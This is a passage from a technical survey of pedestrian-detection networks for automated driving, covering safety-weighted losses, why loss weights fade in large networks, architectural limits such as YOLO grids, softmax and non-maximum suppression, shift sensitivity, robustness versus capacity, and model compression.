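| RetinaNet, focal loss | 0.881 | 0.441 | 0.782 |
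| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 0.906 | 0.433 | 0.778 |
| FCOS, focal loss | 0.918 | 0.649 | 0.316 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 0.950 | 0.644 | 0.322 |

The drawbacks are small, but the evidence for the gains is limited. The validation data contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so RetinaNet found only about four more of them and FCOS about five more. Using distance alone, without the collision calculation, gave the same recall for critical pedestrians but lower precision. Lowering *γ* to 1 for all pedestrians reduced FCOS's recall for critical pedestrians to 0.830, so it was not an adequate substitute.

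*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. It adds the EC-IoU loss to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path, and trains each version ten times on nuScenes. The average collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with *α* = 2, and to 0.078% with *α* = 4, a reduction of almost 30%. The general detection score dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%, and the planned paths were on average one centimetre farther from those of the human driver. The repeated runs make chance a less likely explanation than in the pedestrian study. However, the test checks planned paths against recorded traffic that cannot react to the car, so it does not measure how often a real car would crash.

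A safety-oriented loss does not necessarily reduce ordinary accuracy. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned two camera-only detectors with EC-IoU, and both mAP and the safety-oriented scores rose slightly. In the earlier work on KITTI, a detector trained with EC-IoU could also achieve a better mAP than one trained with IoU.

All these methods require someone to work out in advance which detection errors are dangerous. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) instead judges errors by their effect on a simulated drive. Gradient descent normally needs a formula that links the network's output to the loss, and a driving simulator with a hand-written braking controller doesn't provide one. The paper therefore uses reinforcement learning, which tries different outputs and makes those with better results more likely.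 It scores each drive in the CARLA simulator on four criteria: avoiding collisions, keeping enough distance, not braking without need, and continuing to move when the road is clear. The penalty for a collision is proportional to the square of the car's speed, as a proxy for injury.

They compared three versions of the same detector on a map that it had not seen in training. The figures are total rule violations, so lower is better:

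| Reward used in training | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy only | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Safety rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 |

In clear weather, training on the rules alone raised accuracy on objects ahead in the car's own lane from 0.54 to 0.84, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.58 on everything else. This trade follows from the rules and shows their weakness, because "everything else" includes a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. The large difference in fog also needs some caution. None of the versions had trained in fog, and the accuracy-only detector recognised just 5% of objects outside its lane there, which made it a weak baseline for comparison.

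### When weights stop working

The main objection to weighting the loss is that the weights may eventually have no effect in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened with a language model trained to classify whether two sentences had the same meaning.

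Loss weights matter when a network is too small to fit all its training examples, because they influence which ones it gets wrong. A network with enough capacity can get every training example right, so there are no errors to trade off. Training continues even then, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and enlarging the network's parameters can always lower it by making the predictions more confident.

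Write *m* for how far an example lies on the correct side of the network's decision boundary, and *s* for the overall size of the parameters. When *s* is large, the weighted loss on the example is roughly

*w* × e^(−*s* *m*) = e^(−*s*(*m* − ln *w* / *s*))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 2.3/*s*. This shift is considerable when *s* is 1 but only 0.023 when *s* is 100, and it keeps shrinking as training continues. The boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, whatever their weights. Mathematicians had proved this for linear networks, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that ordinary networks behave similarly.

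The formula also implies that limiting *s* should restore the effect. Stopping early keeps *s* small. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also limits *s*, and it restored part of the effect in the experiments. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit *s* and did not help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, restored some of the effect for reasons that remain unclear. Byrd and Lipton find regularisation an awkward remedy because the real influence of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, and nobody knows how to choose a penalty that gives the intended influence.

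Leaving out some examples of one class did change the finished networks, so removing harmless examples is not equivalent to repeating severe ones. Repeating severe examples is mathematically the same as weighting them, so its effect should fade in the same way. Removing harmless examples has a lasting effect but wastes data.

Later research has largely confirmed the finding and narrowed it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it on the same collection of images. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that when a linear model can separate the classes, weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary lies. When the model can't separate them, the weights still affect the boundary's position.

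Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of weights in large networks to the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as confidence grows, so a weight only shifts *m* by an amount that shrinks as *s* grows. If the loss fell like 1/(*s* *m*) instead, a weight of 10 would have the same effect as dividing *m* by 10, however large *s* became. They show that losses of this kind restore the effect of weights in large networks. By similar algebra, the effect of Lyssenko and colleagues' method should fade less than that of an ordinary weight, because the method changes an exponent rather than a multiplying factor, but they did not test this.

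Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) offer an explanation for the early benefit of re-weighting in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights that compensated for rarity, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their simplified mathematical model reproduces both this early advantage and its disappearance by the end of training.

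Longer training could also erode the gains from safety weighting in perception components, but Byrd and Lipton's experiment doesn't show that it would. The safety-weighted detectors trained for between four and ten passes, compared with 1,000 in that experiment, and real road scenes are harder to fit than images of cats and dogs. Neither Lyssenko and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report whether their gains last through longer training. A weight of 10 in the training code doesn't guarantee that close pedestrians count ten times as much in the finished network, so engineers have to measure recall for close pedestrians separately. If it is too low, they can also lower the detection threshold, which works regardless of how the network was trained but produces more false alarms.

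### Who decides the weights

Even a weight that works as intended needs a justification. Braband and Schäbe, who work for a railway manufacturer and a certification company, write in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that assessors cannot just count classification errors but have to weight them by importance. They list the justification of the cost function among the questions developers must answer to rule out systematic flaws. A weight of 10 on close pedestrians means that missing one is as bad as missing ten distant ones. That is a safety requirement, although it may appear only in a training script. Whether a bad choice of weight would count as a specification defect is disputed.

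The weights in the published work are based on judgement. Lyssenko and colleagues count time to collision twice as heavily as distance because they consider it the better measure of risk. In their comparison, time to collision alone did slightly better for RetinaNet (by two pedestrians) and slightly worse for FCOS (by four). Their score also leaves out how badly a collision would injure someone. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score for perception that rates severity separately from how necessary it is to perceive an object.

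The sources disagree most about how much false alarms matter. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which concerns a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, treats a false alarm as an annoyance and a miss as an obstacle the user walks into. For self-driving cars, Cheng likewise counts only misses as a safety matter. For an emergency brake that assists a human driver, however, Cheng considers false alarms more serious, because the driver can make up for a miss, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The same detector could therefore need a loss function that gives more weight to misses in one product and to false alarms in another.

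Heavy weights can also make a system useless by causing too many false alarms. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), a program predicted failures of simulated robots, with a penalty of 25 units for each missed collision. Fixed weights raised the recall for collisions from 0.850 to 0.966, with a false alarm rate of 41%. Adaptive weights raised recall further, to 0.984, but the false alarm rate reached 80%. According to the study, the adaptive setting is defensible only where a collision is catastrophic compared with an interruption.

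Expressing errors in physical units can make such choices easier to check. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a false detection by how much speed the car loses to it, and a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. In one of its examples, a non-existent object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Engineers can compare the lost speed and required braking with what brakes and passengers tolerate, but someone still has to decide how much lost speed is acceptable to avoid one emergency stop.

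## How architecture limits what a network can see and say

Changing the weights in a loss function only helps if the network can produce the better answer. A network that receives one still image at a time cannot measure how fast a pedestrian is walking, however heavily the loss penalizes speed errors, because a still image does not contain that information. Developers accept limits like this when they choose an architecture, usually before they have trained anything.

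Researchers disagree about whether such limits are inherent, but their views mostly concern different things. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, count architecture among the "acquired" causes of a network's weaknesses, along with data and training, because developers can change it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, place some architectural properties, such as linear decision boundaries and the lack of causal reasoning, in a network's "nature", and consider them harder to fix than poor data. Nobody knows how to give a network causal reasoning through a simple configuration change. Developers can quickly change a grid size, a class list or a clean-up rule, but the replacement has often brought a limit of its own.

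### A fixed number of boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the family to which SMIRK's detector belongs. The original version resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. The cell that contains an object's centre has to detect that object. Each cell outputs two boxes, making 98 for the whole image, and one set of probabilities for the 20 classes in the training data. Each box consists of five numbers (horizontal and vertical position, width, height and confidence).

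This format rules out some correct answers. If three people have their centres in one cell, the cell has no box for the third. If a person and a dog share a cell, the detector cannot label one box "person" and the other "dog", because both boxes use the same class probabilities.

A camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view sees a strip about 58 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, so each of the grid's seven columns covers about 8 metres. Ten schoolchildren waiting at a kerb fit easily into that width, and the detector may have only two boxes for them. Giving each child ten times the weight in the loss would not add a third box. Redmon and colleagues report that their detector struggles with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, and with objects of unusual proportions.

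The next version, YOLOv2, has a less restrictive output format. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), it uses a grid of 13 by 13 cells with five boxes each, and every box has its own class. That makes 845 boxes, and each column of cells now covers about 4.4 metres at the same distance. Each box starts from one of five predefined shapes, called anchor boxes, which the network adjusts. Well-chosen shapes improve accuracy, so developers now also have to decide in advance what proportions objects usually have.

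### A fixed list of classes

Many classifiers end with a formula called softmax, which turns a score *z* for each class into a probability:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so if a mattress is lying on the road, softmax still divides the full probability among the three classes.

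Detectors usually also have a "background" or "no object" option, but the rest of the car's software treats this as nothing to report, not as an object of some other kind. A detector can therefore only mislabel an unlisted object or miss it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets don't include, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. That is better than missing them, but the label affects what the car does next. If the planning software assumes a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h and the rider is doing 20 km/h, the predicted position will be off by about 8 metres after two seconds.

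Developers can add a class called "other", but the network has to learn it from examples, and no collection of examples covers everything that might appear on a road.

### Confidence far from the training data

An unfamiliar object would be less of a problem if it always received a low confidence. For many networks, mathematics rules out any such guarantee. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a network can become almost certain of its answer as inputs move far away from the training data. Their result concerns ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies and adds numbers and then replaces negative results with zero. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

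1. As long as the same results are negative, the network is a linear function of its input *x*. The score of class *k* is then *v*ₖ·*x* + *b*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *b*ₖ are constants.
2. A finite network has finitely many combinations of negative and positive results. They divide the space of all inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides and no dents.
3. Multiply *x* by a growing factor *α*, so that the input moves away from zero in a straight line. A straight line cannot return to such a region after leaving it, so from some value of *α* onwards it stays in one region for good.
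4. In that region, the score of class *k* is *α*(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *b*ₖ. Unless two classes happen to tie, the class with the largest *v*ₖ·*x* pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to *α*.
5. Softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of 0.5*α*, the winning class has a probability of 0.73 at *α* = 2, 0.993 at *α* = 10 and 0.99995 at *α* = 20.

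The theorem shows that nothing in an ordinary ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger. It does not show that a mattress will be classified as a pedestrian with 99% confidence, because pixel values have a maximum, so a camera cannot produce an image with an arbitrarily large *α*. The proof also does not apply directly to transformers, a newer type of network, because some of their operations are not piecewise linear.

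A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant, which Sämann and colleagues list as a simple and effective method. It works on data similar to those used to choose the constant, but far from the data, dividing by 2 only means *α* must be about twice as large for the same confidence. Abrecht and colleagues also note that such corrections work less well outside the training distribution, and that softmax values are not probabilities of being right, since they are calculated as if the list of classes were complete. This is one reason SMIRK has a separate check for unfamiliar objects.

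### When the clean-up step deletes a person

A detector's output format includes any processing that ordinary code applies to its boxes. The usual step is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the best remaining box. NMS thus treats any two boxes that overlap strongly as the same object. This is often wrong in a crowd, but it is safe for SMIRK because its simulated road never has more than one pedestrian.

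Suppose two people of the same size stand at almost the same distance from the camera, one partly behind the other. Their boxes have width *w* and height *h*, and one is offset sideways by *d*. The boxes share an area of (*w* − *d*)*h* and together cover (*w* + *d*)*h*, so

IoU = (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*)

This exceeds a threshold *t* when *d* is less than *w*(1 − *t*)/(1 + *t*). At the common threshold of 0.5, the limit is *w*/3. If each box spans 60 centimetres in the real world, NMS deletes the less confident box whenever the two people's centres are less than 20 centimetres apart as seen from the camera. At a threshold of 0.7, the limit is about 11 centimetres.

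The detector is less likely to discard one of two overlapping people's boxes if the people differ in size. If a child stands in front of an adult, and the child's box is 60% as wide and 60% as tall as the adult's and lies entirely inside it, the IoU is 0.36 and the detector keeps both boxes.

Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, measured how often non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes correct boxes in CrowdHuman, a public collection of crowd photographs. They treated the labelled boxes of all 99,481 people in the validation set as the output of a perfect detector. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 left 90,232 boxes, removing more than 9% of the people. A threshold of 0.7 removed only about 1%, but a real detector with that threshold produced some 50,000 redundant or false boxes.

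Other experiments found the same trade-off. In *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2020), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 found more people but considerably worsened a miss-rate index that takes false detections into account. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) varied the threshold on crowded pedestrian scenes and calls the trade-off unavoidable for any fixed value. At a threshold of zero, suppression deleted every box that overlapped a more confident one. Higher thresholds restored the missing people but also let through confident false detections.

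Several repairs keep NMS but change its rule. One lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, and another estimates how crowded each part of the image is and adjusts the threshold there. Huang and colleagues argue that the first still lets through many false detections and that crowding is hard to estimate. Their own detector predicts a second box around the visible part of each person, and NMS compares only these visible-part boxes. In one of their examples, two people's full boxes had an IoU of 0.63, while their visible parts had an IoU of 0.18. With the same network, the new rule raised recall from 88.6% to 93.3%. However, it requires annotators to mark the visible part of every person as well as the whole.

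*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes post-processing as a step that prevents, detects or compensates for a network's errors. Post-processing such as non-maximum suppression (NMS) can also add errors, and engineers who test only the network's raw boxes will miss those errors.

### Detectors without a clean-up step

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) removed NMS in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Their detector, DETR, has 100 slots, and each outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. The loss then pushes the unpaired slots towards "no object". If two slots describe the same person, the loss penalises one of them, so training discourages duplicates.

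For this to work, each slot's output has to depend on what the other slots contain. DETR achieves this with several layers of attention, which recomputes the numbers in each slot as a weighted mix of the numbers in all slots. Carion and colleagues tested whether NMS still helped by applying it after each layer. NMS improved the results of the first layer, where the slots have not yet exchanged information, but made those of the last layers slightly worse because it deleted correct detections.

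On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, DETR and Faster R-CNN, an established detector that uses NMS, both reached an average precision of 42.0 with the same number of parameters. DETR was much better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). That trade-off is bad for a car, which has to detect distant pedestrians who appear small in the image. DETR also needed 500 passes through the training data, while this Faster R-CNN was trained for about 109, already an unusually large number for that detector.

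The slots also limit DETR to reporting at most 100 objects, and its performance declines well before that. The researchers filled a 10 by 10 grid with copies of one object and hid some of them at random. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only 30 on average when all 100 were visible. They suspect this is because such images are so unlike the training data, which contain about seven objects per image. DETR did better on a more natural test, finding all 24 giraffes in a composite picture even though no training image had more than 13.

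| Detector | Boxes per image | Limit on nearby objects | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 98 | two per cell, with shared class probabilities | NMS |
| YOLOv2 | 845 | five per cell | NMS |
| DETR | 100 | none locally, but 100 in the whole image | learned in training |

Later designs have reduced some of the drawbacks. *Efficient DETR* (2021) describes a successor, Deformable DETR, that uses features at several resolutions to detect small objects better and has each slot draw on a few points of the image instead of all of it.

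### What remains of a distant pedestrian

Small objects are hard to detect partly because most networks reduce the image's resolution from layer to layer, which saves computation. The first stage of DETR reduces width and height by a factor of 32, so each cell of the resulting map corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels.

Take a camera that produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a field of view of 60 degrees. Near the centre of the image, an object *s* metres across at a distance of *Z* metres covers about 1,663 × *s*/*Z* pixels. For a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, this gives:

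| Distance | Pixels (height × width) | Cells after reduction by 8 | Cells after reduction by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 146 × 42 | 18 × 5.2 | 4.5 × 1.3 |
| 40 m | 73 × 21 | 9.1 × 2.6 | 2.3 × 0.6 |
| 80 m | 36 × 10 | 4.5 × 1.3 | 1.1 × 0.3 |

At 80 metres and a reduction by a factor of 32, the pedestrian takes up about a third of the width of one cell, and the rest is background. In SMIRK's 752-pixel-wide images, with the same field of view, the pedestrian would be only 14 pixels tall and 4 pixels wide before any reduction.

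The feature map may still contain information about the person. A square of 32 by 32 colour pixels contains 3,072 values, and DETR keeps 2,048 numbers for each cell, so there is room for much of the detail. But the network has to learn to encode a small person and everything around them in the same numbers, and it will do so only if this lowers the training loss.

On COCO, resolution appears to affect how well networks detect small objects. When Carion and colleagues doubled the resolution of DETR's feature map, average precision on small objects rose from 20.5 to 22.5, but speed dropped from 28 to 12 images per second. A version of Faster R-CNN that combined several resolutions scored 26.6 on small objects and ran faster than a version with a single enlarged map, which scored 22.9.

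### Moving the image by one pixel

Reducing the resolution has a less obvious effect, which is that the output can depend on exactly where an object falls on the pixel grid. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with a row of eight pixels:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

A common way to halve the resolution is max-pooling, which keeps the larger number of each pair. A striped row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the row is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and max-pooling turns it into 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no stripes.

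This is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. According to the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail. Engineers therefore normally blur a signal before discarding samples. Zhang added a blur after taking the maxima and before discarding every second value. The two results then become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ much less than before.

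Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect of a one-pixel shift on convolutional networks, the standard type for images, which apply the same small filters at every position. They shifted 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, by one pixel each, a change no person could see. When they cropped the photographs as in training, the network's top answer changed for 5% to 14% of them, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it changed for up to about 30%.

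Besides architecture, the software package and the kind of image affect how often a small shift changes a network's answer. ResNet-50 changed its answer for 6% of the cropped images in one package's version and for 14% in another's. The kind of image mattered even more. The answer almost never changed for photographs that closely resembled training images, such as a dog's face filling the frame, but it changed for nearly 30% of the least typical ones. Training had taught the networks to ignore small shifts only in pictures like those they had trained on. A pedestrian who is 14 pixels tall looks little like those close-ups, so what the networks learned may not carry over.

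Blurring helped only a little. With it, Zhang's ResNet-50 gave the same answer for two shifted versions of an image 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. Azulay and Weiss then tested Zhang's improved networks on shrunken photographs and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers. They explain why using the example of a dot that, after blurring and downsampling, becomes either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on its position. The total is 8 either way, but if the next layer sets values below 5 to zero, the dot disappears in the first case and remains in the second.

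Never reducing the resolution would completely remove a network's sensitivity to shifts in the image. A small network built this way was unaffected by shifts and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but its images were only 32 pixels wide. A camera image would require far too much computation.

All these experiments used networks that classify whole photographs. Detectors in cars have a related problem, because the car's movement constantly shifts the image. Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that find an object in some video frames and miss it in others, although the frames hardly differ. This makes the object harder for tracking software to follow. A system that acts on a single image has no tracker to make up for a missed object.

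### What transformers changed

Many recent networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and relate the patches to one another by attention. This gives every part of the network access to the whole image, but Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. The patches form a fixed grid, so when the image moves one pixel sideways, each patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this as a separate source of aliasing.

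Some researchers hoped that very large training sets would make special designs unnecessary. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this on several networks, including DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large collection of images. For each image, they looked for the most damaging one-pixel shift and recorded whether it changed the predicted class and whether it changed which other image was most similar according to the network's internal features.

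| Network | Type | Class changed | Most similar image changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional, newer and larger | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | transformer | 6.6% | 37.6% |

The newer networks are clearly more stable, but the transformer has no advantage over the large convolutional network. The last column matters because developers often reuse a general-purpose network's features and train only a small final part for their own task. A stable class on ImageNet does not guarantee that the features are stable enough for a different task.

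Designs that promise complete immunity to shifts also depend on how researchers define a shift. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) tested its method with circular shifts, in which the pixels that leave the image on one side reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss took a network that is provably immune to circular shifts and shifted its input images by one pixel in this realistic way. The network did better than any other in the table, but the image it rated most similar still changed in about 10% of cases and the class in 2.7%.

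The available remedies change either the network or its input. Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the transformer with downsampling that avoids aliasing and attention whose output moves with the image. They report competitive accuracy and greater robustness to the worst shifts than other models of similar size. Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and use a fixed formula to select one crop of each image, so that an image and its shifted copy usually yield the same crop. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of predicted classes that changed after a shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

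*Phase Marginalization* also keeps the network fixed. It runs the network several times with the patch grid in different positions, realigns the outputs and averages them. Each position needs a full run, so if a network takes 22 milliseconds per image, as SMIRK's detector does, four positions processed one after another take 88 milliseconds. A car at 70 km/h travels 1.7 metres in 88 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 metres in 22.

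## Model capacity and the many networks that fit the same data

The time available for each image also limits a network's capacity, because more parameters usually mean more arithmetic. A network with too little capacity cannot make all the distinctions its task requires. One with a great deal of capacity can, but many different settings of its parameters fit the training data equally well, and the data do not determine which one training will produce.

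### Too little capacity and too much

Curve fitting illustrates the traditional view of capacity. A straight line underfits points that lie along a parabola because it cannot follow their curve, however many points there are. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points can overfit by passing through all of them, including any measured wrongly, and may swing wildly in between.

Underfitting tends to hurt rare cases, because a network that cannot get everything right lowers its average loss most by getting the common cases right. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained two YOLOv8 detectors, one with 43.7 million parameters and one with 11.2 million, on 70,000 driving images. From the large detector to the small one, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.685 to 0.613 on pedestrians, from 0.522 to 0.453 on cyclists,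 and from 0.503 to 0.440 on motorcyclists. They conclude that the small network lacks the capacity for underrepresented classes. However, the score for pedestrians, by far the most common of the three groups, fell by 11%, compared with 13% for the other two. The experiment is clear evidence that capacity helps, but only slight evidence that rare groups suffer most without it.

The textbook advice to choose a medium-sized network is based on the idea that error on new data falls as capacity grows, then rises as overfitting sets in. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings that do not fit this idea. In double descent, error on new data rises near the size at which a network can just fit every training example, but falls again as the network grows further. In benign overfitting, a network fits even wrongly labelled examples perfectly and still does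 well on new data. A common explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity has few ways to fit all the examples, so the fit it learns may be contorted. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and gradient descent tends to find a fairly smooth one.

Large networks can avoid the classical penalty for overfitting, but many different networks still fit the same data. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with two groups of points on a plane, separated by an empty strip. Many boundaries through the strip separate the groups perfectly. A test set from the same source also has few points in the strip, so it cannot show which boundary is right. The choice of boundary matters when the network is in use and receives an input that falls in the strip.

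### Why robustness takes more capacity

An accurate network may still change its answer when someone slightly alters the image. Attackers can compute which small change to the pixels raises the loss most, and use it to create an adversarial example. Developers can defend against this by training the network on such examples, so that it learns to give the same answer for every image close to a training image. A simple decision boundary may be enough to separate the original images, but one that is also some distance from all of them usually has to curve more.

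In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues tested how much capacity a network needs to resist attacks. They repeatedly doubled the size of a tiny network trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Small networks learned to read digits in ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained on strong attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. Size was not enough for harder images. On small colour photographs, an attack-trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images but only 45.8% under the strongest attack.

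Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable under certain conditions. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small *L* means that the function is smooth everywhere. Their law, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

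*L* ≥ constant × (*ε*/*σ*) × √(*nd*/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of values in each input and *p* the number of parameters. The noise level *σ*² measures how unpredictable the labels are even given the exact input, and *ε* is how far the training error is below *σ*².

The digit dataset has *n* = 60,000 images, each with *d* = 784 pixels (28 by 28). With *p* = 60,000 parameters, about enough to fit the labels, √(*nd*/*p*) is 28. Reducing it to 1 takes *nd* parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes *d* times as many parameters as just fitting them.

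The idea of the proof is to count functions:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* and assign the labels +1 and −1 at random. In many high-dimensional distributions, the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so it rarely produces both labels. The probability that it matches all *n* labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²).
2. A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions, again leaving out logarithms.
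3. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(*p* − *nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *L* is at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

The law assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. It also assumes that the inputs have the clustering property in step 1 (isoperimetry) and that the labels contain some noise, which the network fits. Nobody has shown that camera images satisfy isoperimetry. Their *d* is also uncertain, because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for the digits, which gives a required size of 1 to 10 million parameters, near the range in the experiments. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, at least ten times the size of the robustly trained networks of the time. They call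 this comparison "highly speculative".

The law gives a minimum size but does not guarantee that a network above it will be robust. It also concerns the steepest point of the function, which may be far from any image a car will ever record. The law does not apply if developers stop training before the network starts to fit the noise. Von Berg and colleagues extended the result to classifiers, which have no useful Lipschitz constant because their output jumps from one class to another. They instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest class boundary. In their experiments on digits and small photographs, this distance grew with the network's width.

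In other experiments, larger networks were not consistently more robust. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted common gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to an attack that searches for the smallest effective change. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and found that attacks harmed a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one. Adding parameters to a given architecture may make it more robust, but parameter counts are a poor guide to robustness when the architectures differ.

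### Shrinking a network for an on-board computer

Cars, satellites and portable devices have limited memory, power and cooling, so developers often train a large network and then compress it. One method, pruning, removes the parameters that contribute least, usually those closest to zero. Removing individual parameters leaves scattered gaps that ordinary processors cannot use to run faster, so developers who want more speed remove whole filters.

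Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory to a quarter but leaves only 256 possible values. If the parameters of a layer lie between −2 and 2, neighbouring values are 0.016 apart. If one stray parameter stretches the range to between −20 and 20, the spacing grows to 0.16, and every parameter between −0.08 and 0.08 rounds to zero. The network's intermediate results also need ranges, and developers usually set these by running about a thousand calibration images through the network.

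A third method, distillation, trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". An output of 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "cyclist" gives the student more information than the label "pedestrian" does. The law of robustness still applies, and Bubeck and Sellke show that the student's trade-off can improve by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the teacher's size.

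### What compression removes

Compressed networks often keep nearly all of their overall accuracy but, as with the overall score for the chest X-rays, this figure can hide what happens to a small group. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and a detector's recall for them falls from 90% to 50%, its overall recall falls by only 0.8 percentage points. A gain of about 0.8 points for everyone else would leave overall recall unchanged.

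Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared compressed and uncompressed ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Because no two training runs produce quite the same network, they trained 30 for each setting and compared the groups. They tested whether compression changed the accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes relative to the overall accuracy. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common answer among the 30 compressed networks than among the 30 uncompressed ones.

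| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different usual answer |
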